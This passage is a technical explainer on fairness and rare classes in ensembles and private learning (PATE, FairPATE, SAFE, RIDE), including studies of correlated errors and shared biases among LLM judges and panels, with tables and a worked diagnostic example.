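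Another version requests a label when many more teachers choose a digit than the student's current probabilities would suggest. This could help a rare class, but only if the teachers agree about it. Suppose the student is 95% sure that an 8 is a 3, while 100 of 250 teachers vote for 8 and 90 for 3. The votes for 8 exceed the number the student's probabilities suggest by at most 100, so the noise would have to add at least 75 to reach a threshold of 175. If the total falls short and the student's confidence is high enough, the program reinforces the student's wrong answer.

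*Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (Yaghini, Liu et al., 2023) adds a fairness test to the skipping rule. Its program, FairPATE, also leaves a record unlabeled if labeling it would push the statistical parity difference above a chosen limit. On UTKFace, at an ε of 3, it answered 84% of requests with a limit of 0.05 and 89% with 0.10. The looser limit also raised accuracy by 1.5%. The rule keeps the groups' rates of each label similar, but it does not check that the labels are correct.

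### A limit on private learning

Some of the harm to rare groups comes from differential privacy itself, whatever the method. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, study populations with a few large subgroups and a great many tiny ones. They assume that the correct label for one subgroup gives no information about the label for another. They prove that if a subgroup appears in the training data fewer than about

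min(log 2 / ε, log(1 / (2δ)))

times, any differentially private algorithm misclassifies it with a probability above (1 − q)/3, where q is the highest probability that any label has before training. With two equally likely labels, this is about 17%.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 1 in 100,000, the result applies to subgroups with fewer than about seven examples. Changing all s examples in a subgroup can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about e^(s · ε), which is below 2 when s is less than log 2 / ε. The algorithm therefore cannot respond strongly to the subgroup's true label. In PATE, five examples can change at most five votes, and noise with a standard deviation of 50 would hide that change.

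Sanyal and colleagues also prove that overall accuracy can hide severe harm. They consider private algorithms with an ε below 1.11 that make no mistakes on subgroups seen more than once. For some populations, such an algorithm has an overall error below 2.5%, but its error on the tiny subgroups is at least 50 percentage points higher. Under very strict privacy the gap can shrink, but only because the algorithm also starts to fail on large subgroups.

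The limit doesn't explain the missing 8s. At an ε of 1 or more, the first result applies only to subgroups with no examples, and Uniyal and colleagues had 500 images of the 8. Real subgroups also share patterns, which the proof assumes they don't. Sanyal and colleagues divided celebrity photographs into small subgroups in two ways, with similar subgroup sizes in both. Private training greatly widened the accuracy gap for one division but not the other. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) notes that there is still no complete theory of which combinations of privacy, accuracy and fairness are possible.

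## Do large language models disagree enough for their biases to cancel?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now label data, grade answers and screen job applications. They often share social biases, and a panel of models that share a bias tends to keep it. Models from competing companies also learn from much of the same public text and make many of the same mistakes. This limits the benefit of combining several models in a panel, which developers often do because they expect the models' faults to differ and cancel out.

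### How often do models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another set of 12,032. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. In the first set, each question has three wrong answers, so random choices among them would match 33% of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. In the second set, where most questions have nine wrong answers, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

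Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known link, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

More accurate models also shared more errors. On the questions with three wrong answers, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts a match rate of about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. For two average models, it predicts 60%. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and more accurate models may choose those more often.

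Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer if each draws one according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what that chance would be for two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the original pair, whose mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options. Suppose two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 70% on questions with four options. Their expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.76, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1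 − 0.52) = 0.5, where 0 means unrelated.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. On two collections of hard questions, similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the rise, and the trend was stronger among models given extra training to follow instructions.

### Shared text and separate shards

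Suppose a single web page gives a mistaken explanation of a rare dialect word. If each model trained on a separate shard of the web, only one would learn the mistake, and the others would outvote it. If all the models train on that page, they can all learn the mistake. Overlapping data thus makes the models share a chance error that voting could otherwise have averaged out. Separate shards would not protect against a stereotype that appears on thousands of pages, because every shard would contain it.

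Overlapping training text is a plausible explanation for the shared errors, but neither study measured the overlap. Similar later training may also contribute. Goel and colleagues do not determine the cause, though their preliminary analysis suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ.

### How much is a panel worth?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences was the one most of 100 people had chosen. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

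effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided as much information as about 2.2 independent judges (9/4.13). Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The panel did better than the average judge, who was right 67.5% of the time, but about the same as the best judge, at 71.8%. On two further datasets the best judge beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But finding the best judge requires a set of correct answers, which the user may not have.

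Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies. Kohli also found the strongest correlation, 0.48, on items whose correct label was "contradiction", which made up only 16.5% of the set. Yet when all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were false "contradiction" labels, so a rare label can still be overused.

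Other tests in 2026 produced similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-member jury drawn from the five strongest small models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

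Errors cancel better when models lean in opposite directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate how positive or how toxic sentences were. Some models consistently rated higher than people did and others lower. Averaging three different models reduced the typical deviation from the human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. Independent deviations of equal size would shrink by about 42%, so the models' deviations were close to independent. However, these figures are averages over all sentences, so they don't show whether the panel treated groups of people more equally.

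In a second task, the models graded another model's answers as right or wrong against the correct answers. Where nearly all judges agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by being too strict and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by being too lenient. The graded answers came from another Gemini model, which may explain the leniency.

Goel and colleagues found wider favouritism of this kind when judges had no answer key. Nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Judges that make similar mistakes would probably favour the same models, so adding more of them would not remove the favouritism.

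### Do models share social biases?

If two models favour opposite groups, a panel can offset their biases, as in the lottery examples of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. However, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) suggests that models often favour the same groups. Across six models and three decision tasks, all 22 gender biases that the researchers detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

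*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports a different shared leaning among 23 models tested on subjective questions, such as whether a text is offensive. The models best reproduced the judgments of White, college-educated people. Instructing a model to answer as a member of a minority group tended to move its answers further from that group's, so a developer can't count on such instructions to make a panel representative.

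Some biases differ between models. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), racial bias in résumé screening changed direction between generations of models, so a mix of old and new models might offset it. The mix would need the right proportions of each, and proportions that work for one job or group may fail for another.

Models can also differ in the size of a bias. When *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) compared eleven models, the average effect of a person's religious appearance was 0.367 for DeepSeek and 0.050 for Llama 4 Maverick. If both are biased in the same direction, averaging them gives an effect of about 0.21, which is smaller than DeepSeek's but about four times Llama's.

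### What happens to group bias in a panel?

The simplest panel is one model answering the same question several times. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude and Llama models predicted the votes of individual Americans. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of people, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Taking the majority of the five runs did not detectably change the error for the worst-served racial or ethnic group.

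*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested teams made up of five copies of one model. Each team discussed 120 real emergency cases and decided how urgently each patient needed care. When the researchers changed only the patient's stated race, the models rated Black patients as slightly more urgent than White patients, and so did the teams in all 20 combinations of five models and four communication patterns.

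Discussion widened the gap in 12 of the combinations, narrowed it in seven and left it unchanged in one, compared with the members' first answers. The gap averaged 0.044 levels on a five-level scale both before and after discussion, so discussion did not reduce the bias overall. This is unsurprising when every member starts with the same bias.

Wang and colleagues had more success when they gave each member a version of the case with a different stated race, or none. When all members could read one another's answers, the gap between members told the patient was Black and those told the patient was White fell by 67% to 94%. Removing race from every version also necessarily closes the gap, and it barely reduced accuracy.

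In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025), Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues tested panels of three different models. Twelve panels predicted who earned over $50,000, and eight predicted credit risk. The models in each panel debated until they agreed, either in an open discussion or after first writing separate drafts. The table shows the gap in accuracy between predictions for men and women, in percentage points, for three of the income panels.

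| Panel | Members' gaps | Open discussion | Separate drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

Across all panels, the median change in the accuracy gap was a 3% decrease for income and an 8% decrease for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit. Madigan and colleagues conclude that panels usually reduce bias slightly and sometimes increase it a lot.

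Their other measures are less uniform than this summary suggests. The median gap in recall fell by 80% on both datasets, while the median gap in precision grew. The recall figures are also fragile because the samples are small. The income test used 488 people, and if they resemble the full dataset, only about 18 were women who earned over $50,000, so one changed answer would shift women's recall by more than 5 points. The first panel in the table had a recall gap of 0.3 points after open discussion and 14.7 points after separate drafts, but different answers about two or three women could account for that difference. The comparison also mixes two changes, because panel members gave reasons for their answers, while single models were instructed not to.

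In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) passed a choice among three people along a chain of four language models. With each step, the probabilities became more concentrated on one person, even when the models were given different professions or tasks. But a move from 60%, 20% and 20% to 70%, 20% and 10% raises their measure of bias even if the favoured person has the best claim. Their finding that the models preferred younger people, women and Black people overall is better evidence of group bias.

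An earlier study, *A Multi-LLM Debiasing Framework* (2024), found that conversation between models reduced bias for several social groups. None of these studies compares the gaps between groups before and after a plain vote among different models, which would be the closest test of Uniyal and colleagues' idea.

### Rejected by one, rejected by all?

Shared errors matter even when nobody combines the models. Different models that make the same errors can reject an applicant everywhere, as Jain and colleagues feared a single shared model would. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that reliance on a common algorithm, or algorithmic monoculture, can also leave employers with worse hires. Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2022 that systems built from the same components tend to fail the same people.

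Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 models that rated 60 résumés against job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers made unrelated choices, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all used the same model for the same job description, 75% would get none. Some of these rejections may have been correct because the applicants were unsuited to the job.

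Merging the models into a panel could cause more applicants to be rejected by every employer. If four of ten models would accept an applicant and ten employers each use a different model, the applicant gets four interviews. If all ten employers instead use the panel's majority vote, the applicant gets none. The panel may make fewer mistakes overall, but every employer would make the same ones.

Peng and Garg argued in 2024 that monoculture can also benefit applicants on average, because the number of jobs stays the same and those who receive many offers can choose the one they like best. When Kim and colleagues simulated 60 applicants competing for 30 jobs, successful applicants got jobs they preferred more when all employers used one model. Monoculture also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent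 one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

Employers did best with the latest model from each company, although these models were more alike than randomly selected ones. Variety therefore has a drawback if it means using weaker models. These averages also don't show who is harmed. If the models all underrate the same group, its members will make up a larger share of the applicants whom every employer rejects.

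### PATE with prompted language models

Language models can also serve as PATE teachers without further training. *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), by Duan and colleagues, introduced PromptPATE. Every teacher is the same pretrained model, but each has different private examples in its prompt, the text it receives before a question. The teachers' noisy vote labels public examples. The owner uses the labeled examples to choose a prompt for the student and releases only that prompt. On the paper's tasks, accuracy matched that of prompts without privacy protection, even under very strict privacy.

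Pretraining eases the shortage of minority examples. Unlike a digit network with only two 8s to learn from, a language model that sorts patients' notes has probably seen text about a rare disease in pretraining, so two examples may be enough to show which label the owner wants. If so, the owner can use many teachers that can each still recognize the rare class.

The drawback is that all the teachers start with the same errors. Each teacher sees different examples, but if the model tends to mistake a certain dialect for hostility, most teachers will repeat the mistake unless most of the prompts contain examples that correct it. In Wood and colleagues' terms, different prompts add variance around a common bias, and adding teachers averages out only the variance. The voting experiment with repeated runs and the emergency teams both fit this pattern, though neither gave the copies different examples.

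PATE's safeguards do not catch an error that most teachers share. If 240 of 250 teachers give the same wrong label, noise will almost never change the result, and a rule that skips contested records will not skip this one. The strong agreement still protects privacy, but it is poor evidence that the label is correct, since the teachers may agree only because they are the same model.

Choosing one label also works badly when many answers are acceptable, as in writing artificial patient records. Suppose 100 teachers each consider ten first names equally suitable. If they choose independently, each name gets about ten votes, and the winner depends on noise. *Hot PATE* (2023), by Cohen and colleagues, coordinates the teachers' random choices. Each teacher still chooses according to its own probabilities, but teachers with similar probabilities tend to pick the same name. In the example, all 100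 would pick the same name, and each of the ten names would win a tenth of the time.

This could help rare groups in artificial data. If every teacher gives a rare diagnosis a 5% probability, a vote for the most likely diagnosis never produces it, much as PATE-GAN produced no 8s. Coordinated choices would produce it about 5% of the time. But "diversity" here means the range of answers each teacher considers possible, rather than disagreement between teachers. A diagnosis that only one teacher's examples support gets at most one vote, which the noise will hide. And if the pretrained model underestimates a diagnosis, say at 2% when the true share is 5%, and the private examples do not correct this, the artificial records will contain too few such patients however many teachers vote.

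## How can an ensemble be built and checked so that the minority gains?

A vote helps a rare class only if enough members classify it correctly and the others don't vote for the same wrong label. The builder can make both more likely, but most ways of giving members more minority examples weaken privacy, lower accuracy on common classes or take more computing time.

### The number of teachers

Using more teachers reduces the effect of privacy noise but leaves each teacher with less data, so the owner has to compromise on the number. The owner should compare ensemble sizes by their recall on a rare class, because neither overall accuracy nor Tran and Fioretto's excess risk measure reliably shows when teachers can no longer recognise that class.

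The vote's recall on the minority class is hard to measure precisely. If the owner holds back 50 of 500 images of the digit 8 and the vote recognises 70% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Such a test can show that 250 teachers are too many, but it is too imprecise to show whether 10 or 15 is better.

The comparison also weakens the privacy guarantee. If the owner trains a student for each of five ensemble sizes, each at an ε of 2, and releases the best, adding the five values gives an upper bound of 10 on the total ε. Measuring recall with noise-free votes doesn't avoid this privacy loss. One training record can change one teacher, and that teacher may decide every close vote, so one person's record could change the measured recall a lot.

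An easier way is to tune on similar public data. Yaghini and colleagues mapped the best combinations of privacy, fairness and accuracy that their method reached on two face datasets, UTKFace and FairFace. The accuracies differed, but the trade-offs had very similar shapes. Yaghini and colleagues suggest that a regulator could set limits using one dataset without seeing the other, provided the tasks are similar. The same approach might work for choosing the number of teachers, though they did not test this. For example, if tests on public digits showed that each teacher needs 25 images of an 8, an owner with 500 such images would use 20 teachers.

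### Even shards

Distributing the 8s evenly ensures that no teacher gets too few by chance. It adds no computing time, but it can weaken the privacy guarantee. If the owner assigns the 8s to the teachers in turn, removing the first 8 would send every later one to a different teacher, so a single record could change every vote.

Shuffling the 8s before dealing them nearly solves this. The privacy analysis can then treat removing a record as moving the last 8 into the gap, which affects at most two teachers. If each record were instead assigned to a teacher at random, independently of the others, removing one would affect only one teacher, so dealing may still require twice as much noise. With 50 teachers and an average of ten 8s each, dealing the 8s evenly probably isn't worth the extra noise.

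### Copies of minority records

The owner could also give each minority record to several teachers. Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Individualized PATE*, worked out what this does to privacy. If r teachers train on a record, changing it can change r votes, and in the worst case all r move from one label to the same other label. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the record's privacy cost per vote is proportional to

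(r / σ)²

To keep the privacy loss the same, σ must grow by a factor of r. The program can't identify which images are 8s, so it must add the larger noise to every vote.

The next table applies this to 500 images of the 8 and 5,000 of every other digit.

| Design | 8s per teacher | Images of each other digit | σ for equal privacy | σ as a share of the teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 teachers, no copies | 2 | 20 | 40 | 16% |
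| 250 teachers, each 8 given to five | 10 | 20 | 200 | 80% |
| 50 teachers, no copies | 10 | 100 | 40 | 80% |

Copying gives each teacher as many 8s as it would get if there were a fifth as many teachers, and the noise is equally large relative to the size of the ensemble. But with fewer teachers, each one also gets five times as many images of the other digits, so using fewer teachers is better at equal privacy.

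Copying makes more sense if some people accept weaker privacy. Mühl and colleagues tested this on the Adult income data, starting with 250 teachers. High earners made up about a quarter of the records. Their ε increased in proportion to the number of copies, while everyone else's was 0.69. The table shows the students' accuracy, with the overall figure calculated from the class sizes.

| Copies of each high earner's record | High earners' ε | Accuracy on low earners | Accuracy on high earners | Overall |
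|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 98.0% | 24.8% | 79.9% |
| 2 | 1.39 | 86.2% | 63.4% | 80.6% |
| 3 | 2.08 | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 2.77 | 73.8% | 83.6% | 76.2% |

Two copies raised accuracy on high earners by almost 39 points without lowering overall accuracy. The teachers' results also match Condorcet's threshold of 50%. Without copies, the average teacher was right about 48.8% of high earners and 92.6% of low earners. Voting lowered accuracy on high earners to 46.3% and raised it on low earners to 97.1%, which widened the gap. With three copies, the average teacher was right about 79.4% of high earners, and voting raised this to 85.2%.

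However, the minority gave up some privacy for this improvement. Mühl and colleagues intend the method for people who have given informed consent, and they warn that uneven privacy levels can create bias as well as reduce it.

Much of the gain may also be possible without extra privacy loss. Mühl and colleagues kept the number of records per teacher constant, so three copies made the two classes about equally common in each shard. A teacher can get the same balance by repeating its own minority records. This adds no privacy loss because each record still affects only one teacher, but it corrects only the imbalance, not the shortage of minority records.

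### Pretraining and specialised groups

Pretraining on public data eases the shortage without using any privacy budget. *SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ensembles designed for deleting data. Every member used the same large vision network, pretrained on public photographs and then frozen. Each member trained only a small add-on, called an adapter, on its own data.

When CIFAR-100 was split into 256 random shards, each ensemble member had about two training images per class, yet the ensemble reached 77.6% accuracy, compared with 83.1% without sharding. Each of the 250 teachers in Uniyal and colleagues' study also had two images of the digit 8, but these networks were not pretrained and almost never recognised an 8. The comparison is loose because CIFAR-100 has no rare class and Uniyal and colleagues added privacy noise.

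Pretraining helps less when the task is unlike the public data. On Stanford Cars, where the classes are car models, accuracy fell from 75.7% without sharding to 7.0% with 256 shards. Dukler and colleagues think the pretrained network already contains most of what members would otherwise learn from one another's data, but only if the public and private images are similar.

The SAFE method also changes which data each member is trained on. It sorts the data into small single-class shards, then links these into groups that share data internally and cover only some of the classes. Suppose the owner divides CIFAR-100 into 64 parts. A random part has about 8 images of each of the 100 classes. If each part covers only 25 classes, it has about 31 images of each, and deleting a record takes the same amount of work. The drawback is that only 16 of the 64 models can then recognize any given class.

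Averaged over seven image datasets, a model without sharding was 85.0% accurate. The sharded ensembles compared as follows.

| Method | 8 parts | 64 parts | 256 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shards | 81.4% | 68.5% | 63.3% |
| Random shards plus class averages | 81.4% | 69.3% | 73.8% |
| SAFE | 82.8% | 79.4% | 77.6% |

The middle row adds a simple classifier, also included in SAFE, that compares an image with the average of each class's training images. With 64 parts, nearly all of SAFE's advantage came from the grouping, but with 256 parts most of it came from the class averages. The results may slightly overstate SAFE's performance, because Dukler and colleagues tried several layouts and reported the best.

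One experiment compared how well ensembles recognised 126 kinds of object in photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. When members learned from one style each, random shards scored 85.1% on photographs and 59.3% on sketches. SAFE with connections between styles scored 90.4% and 68.1%. Sketches, the weaker style, gained more, so the gap fell from 26 points to 22.

For a rare digit, the choice of classes in each group would matter, because a member trained only on 8s and 0s can't learn to tell 8s from 3s. Privacy is another obstacle, because SAFE was built for deletion and its ordinary version adds no noise. When Dukler and colleagues used differential privacy to limit what members could learn from connected shards, accuracy on Stanford Cars with eight parts dropped from 62.1% to 51.0%.

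### Balanced bagging

If there is no privacy requirement, all members can train on the same minority examples. In one form of balanced bagging, called underbagging, each member trains on all the minority examples and an equally large random sample of the majority. With 500 minority records and 45,000 others, each member would train on about 1% of the majority, but the samples of 100 members would together cover about two thirds of it.

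*CLIMB* tested 29 methods for handling imbalanced classes on 73 tabular datasets, using single decision trees and ensembles of 100 trees. On the least imbalanced datasets, an ordinary single tree had a balanced accuracy of 72.1% (the average of its recall on each class). Balancing a single tree's data by discarding majority records raised this only to 73.3%, while underbagging, which combines many trees balanced this way, raised it to 79.7%. But the 29 methods don't include ordinary bagging, so the results don't show how much of that gain an ensemble would achieve without balancing.

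In the same benchmark, balancing often made single trees worse, especially on very uneven data. Mislabelling 10% of the records also reduced performance, by about as much as a 500% increase in the imbalance, so checking the minority's labels may be a better use of effort than designing a new ensemble.

Underbagging is relatively fast, since each member trains on little data. Methods that enlarge the minority with copies or artificial examples take the most computing time. *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (Liu and Luo, 2026) compared more than 40 methods on 57 datasets and found that none was best under all conditions.

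PATE can't use underbagging across its teachers. If all 50 teachers trained on every 8, one record could change 50 votes, and the noise needed to hide that change would drown out a unanimous decision.

### Experts for rare classes

Some image classifiers assign different members to common and rare classes, which can greatly reduce accuracy on the common ones. On iNaturalist 2018, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, a two-branch network called BBN raised accuracy on the rarest species from 57.2% to 65.3% but lowered it on the most common from 72.2% to 49.4%.

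*Long-tailed Recognition by Routing Diverse Distribution-Aware Experts* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method called RIDE that avoids this. The experts share a network's early layers, and each has its own smaller set of later layers. Every expert learns from all the classes. Training penalises each expert for its own mistakes and rewards it for giving different probabilities from the others. A separate component, the router, adds more experts only when an image seems ambiguous. With four experts, RIDE scored 70.9% on the most common species and 73.1% on the rarest.

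Diversity accounts for only a small part of the gain. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, the starting method scored 42.0%. Using four experts raised this to 46.3%, and training each on its own mistakes raised it to 47.8%. Rewarding disagreement among the experts added another 0.9 points. *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition* (2021) reports that this reward does not make the experts visibly diverse. Its method instead trains each expert for a different balance of classes, which gave better results.

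Most of the shared error also remained. Wang and colleagues trained 20 models on different random samples and checked whether the models' most common answer was right. That answer was wrong on 81% of images from the rarest classes with the starting method and on 74% with RIDE.

RIDE no longer leads on accuracy. *LIFT+* (2025) reports 80.4% on iNaturalist 2018 from fine-tuning one large pretrained network, against 72.6% for RIDE. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) lists a later variant of RIDE at 73.9%. These results support pretraining over training from scratch, but they do not show that one model is better than several. In *SciLT* (2026), fine-tuning helped rare classes more than common ones on two other benchmarks, but the fine-tuning methods it compared brought only marginal gains on iNaturalist.

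### Giving fairer members more weight

An ensemble could give more votes to members that treat groups more equally. However, Schweighofer and colleagues found that weighting did not significantly improve on equal weights.

Weighting is especially unpromising for teachers with random shards, because they all have the same expected gap. One that looks fair may only have been lucky. If the owner tests each teacher on 50 held-out 8s, chance alone gives the measured recall a standard deviation of up to 7 points. Extra weight also weakens privacy. Mühl and colleagues show that a record whose teacher has a weight of 2 can change the count as much as a record copied to two teachers.

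Correcting the members or the result directly is more reliable than using an ensemble alone. *An Empirical Study of Modular Bias Mitigators and Ensembles* (2022) reports that ensembles alone made disparate impact slightly worse, though less volatile. Explicit corrections almost always improved disparate impact, with or without an ensemble. Group-specific thresholds and FairSISA's adjustments are examples of such corrections.

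### Fairness rules inside PATE

*SF-PATE* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) adds a fairness rule to training in two ways. In the first, every teacher must keep a chosen measure, such as the true-positive rate, nearly equal across groups, and the rest of PATE stays the same. In the second, the teachers vote on which group each public example belongs to, and the student itself satisfies the rule, using these noisy group labels.

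Fair teachers can still produce an unfair vote, but Tran and colleagues prove that

unfairness of the vote ≤ η

for measures that are rates between 0 and 1. Here η is the largest difference between any group and the whole population in how often a set of combined outcomes occurs, where an outcome is all the teachers' answers together with the correct label. In the earlier example where a majority vote rejected everyone in group B, no pattern of answers occurs in both groups, so η is 0.5 and the theorem allows a large gap.

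In tests on four datasets of records, both versions usually combined accuracy and fairness better than earlier private methods, and their average accuracy was within 2% of that of models without privacy. Training them on income data took under a minute, compared with about 20 minutes for a rival method based on DP-SGD. However, the privacy guarantee covers only a person's group, or the group and the label, rather than the whole record.

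Tran and colleagues note that the first version needs enough people from every group in each shard. A teacher trained on only two 8s could memorise both and meet an equal-accuracy rule on its training data, yet fail on new 8s. The second version avoids this because only the student has to meet the rule.

The point at which the owner applies the rule affects privacy as well. Suppose a program discards records before training until two groups have nearly equal rates of each label. Removing one person can change which other records the program keeps. Yaghini and colleagues prove that, for a filter that handles records in a fixed order, the guarantee weakens from ε to K · ε, where

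K = 2 + ⌈2γ / (1 − γ)⌉

γ is the largest difference allowed, and the brackets mean rounding up. With γ = 0.05, K is 3. Applying the rule to the student costs no extra privacy but wastes some of the budget on labels that the owner then throws away. FairPATE therefore applies it during the vote.

On UTKFace, with the statistical parity difference held to 0.01, FairPATE was 83.8% accurate at an ε of 8.65, compared with 81.2% at an ε of 8 for a version of DP-SGD with a fairness penalty. But FairPATE's finished model answered only 78% of requests, because it also declined any whose answer would exceed the disparity limit. Under strict privacy, DP-SGD could be much more accurate. On coloured digits at an ε of 1, it scored 88.8% and FairPATE 73.8%, with the same disparity.

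### A worked check

Suppose an owner has trained 50 teachers on digits with few 8s and tests them on held-out images. The figures below are invented.

| Digit | Images per teacher | Average teacher's accuracy | Noise-free vote's accuracy | Most common wrong label | Its share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95% | 98% | 7 | 2% |
| 4 | 100 | 78% | 82% | 9 | 17% |
| 5 | 100 | 55% | 93% | 3 | 20% |
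| 8 | 10 | 41% | 46% | 3 | 38% |

The average teacher is poor at both 5s and 8s, but voting makes up for this only on the 5s. Wrong votes on 5s are scattered, so the correct label usually has a clear lead. On 8s, the digit 3 gets almost as many votes as the correct label and wins on many images.

To find out why a class does badly, the owner also needs one model trained on all the data and the result of the noisy vote. For each class,

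errors of the noisy vote = errors of the full-data model + loss from splitting the data + loss from noise

| Digit | Full-data model | Noise-free vote | Noisy vote | Loss from splitting | Loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 98% | 1 point | 0 points |
| 4 | 84% | 82% | 82% | 2 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 96% | 93% | 80% | 3 points | 13 points |
| 8 | 93% | 46% | 45% | 47 points | 1 point |

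The errors on 4s come mainly from a mistake the models share. Even the full-data model misclassifies 16% of them, and the teachers' wrong votes are mostly for 9. The owner can confirm this by checking whether the full-data model also mistakes the same images for 9s. If training that model on half the data makes little difference, more data of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the owner should look for wrong labels or try a different type of network.

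The teachers recognise 8s poorly because each shard contains too few of them. The full dataset contains enough information, since the model trained on all of it recognises 93% of the 8s, but the average teacher recognises only 41%. Splitting the data lowered accuracy on 8s by 52 percentage points, and voting recovered 5 of those points, which is a direct measure of how much the teachers' diversity helped.

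Noise overturns many of the vote's correct decisions on 5s. The loss on 8s is 1 point, but noise may still change many of those decisions if it corrects almost as many as it spoils. The owner should therefore also count how often noise changes the label.

Small differences in such a table may be due to chance. The owner should test every version on the same images, average several full-data models and repeat the noisy vote many times. The owner should also test the student separately, because it can be less accurate than the vote. In the Adult experiment without copies, the vote's labels were right for 46% of high earners, but the student, which learned from only 88 labels, was right for 25%. If the held-out images are private, publishing the table would reveal information that PATE's ε does not cover.

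In this example, changing the number of teachers would help one digit and hurt the other. More teachers would protect the 5s from noise but leave even fewer 8s in each shard. Training the student on vote shares could help the 5s without changing the shards. Pretraining the teachers could help both digits, because they would recognise more 8s and agree more often on the 5s.
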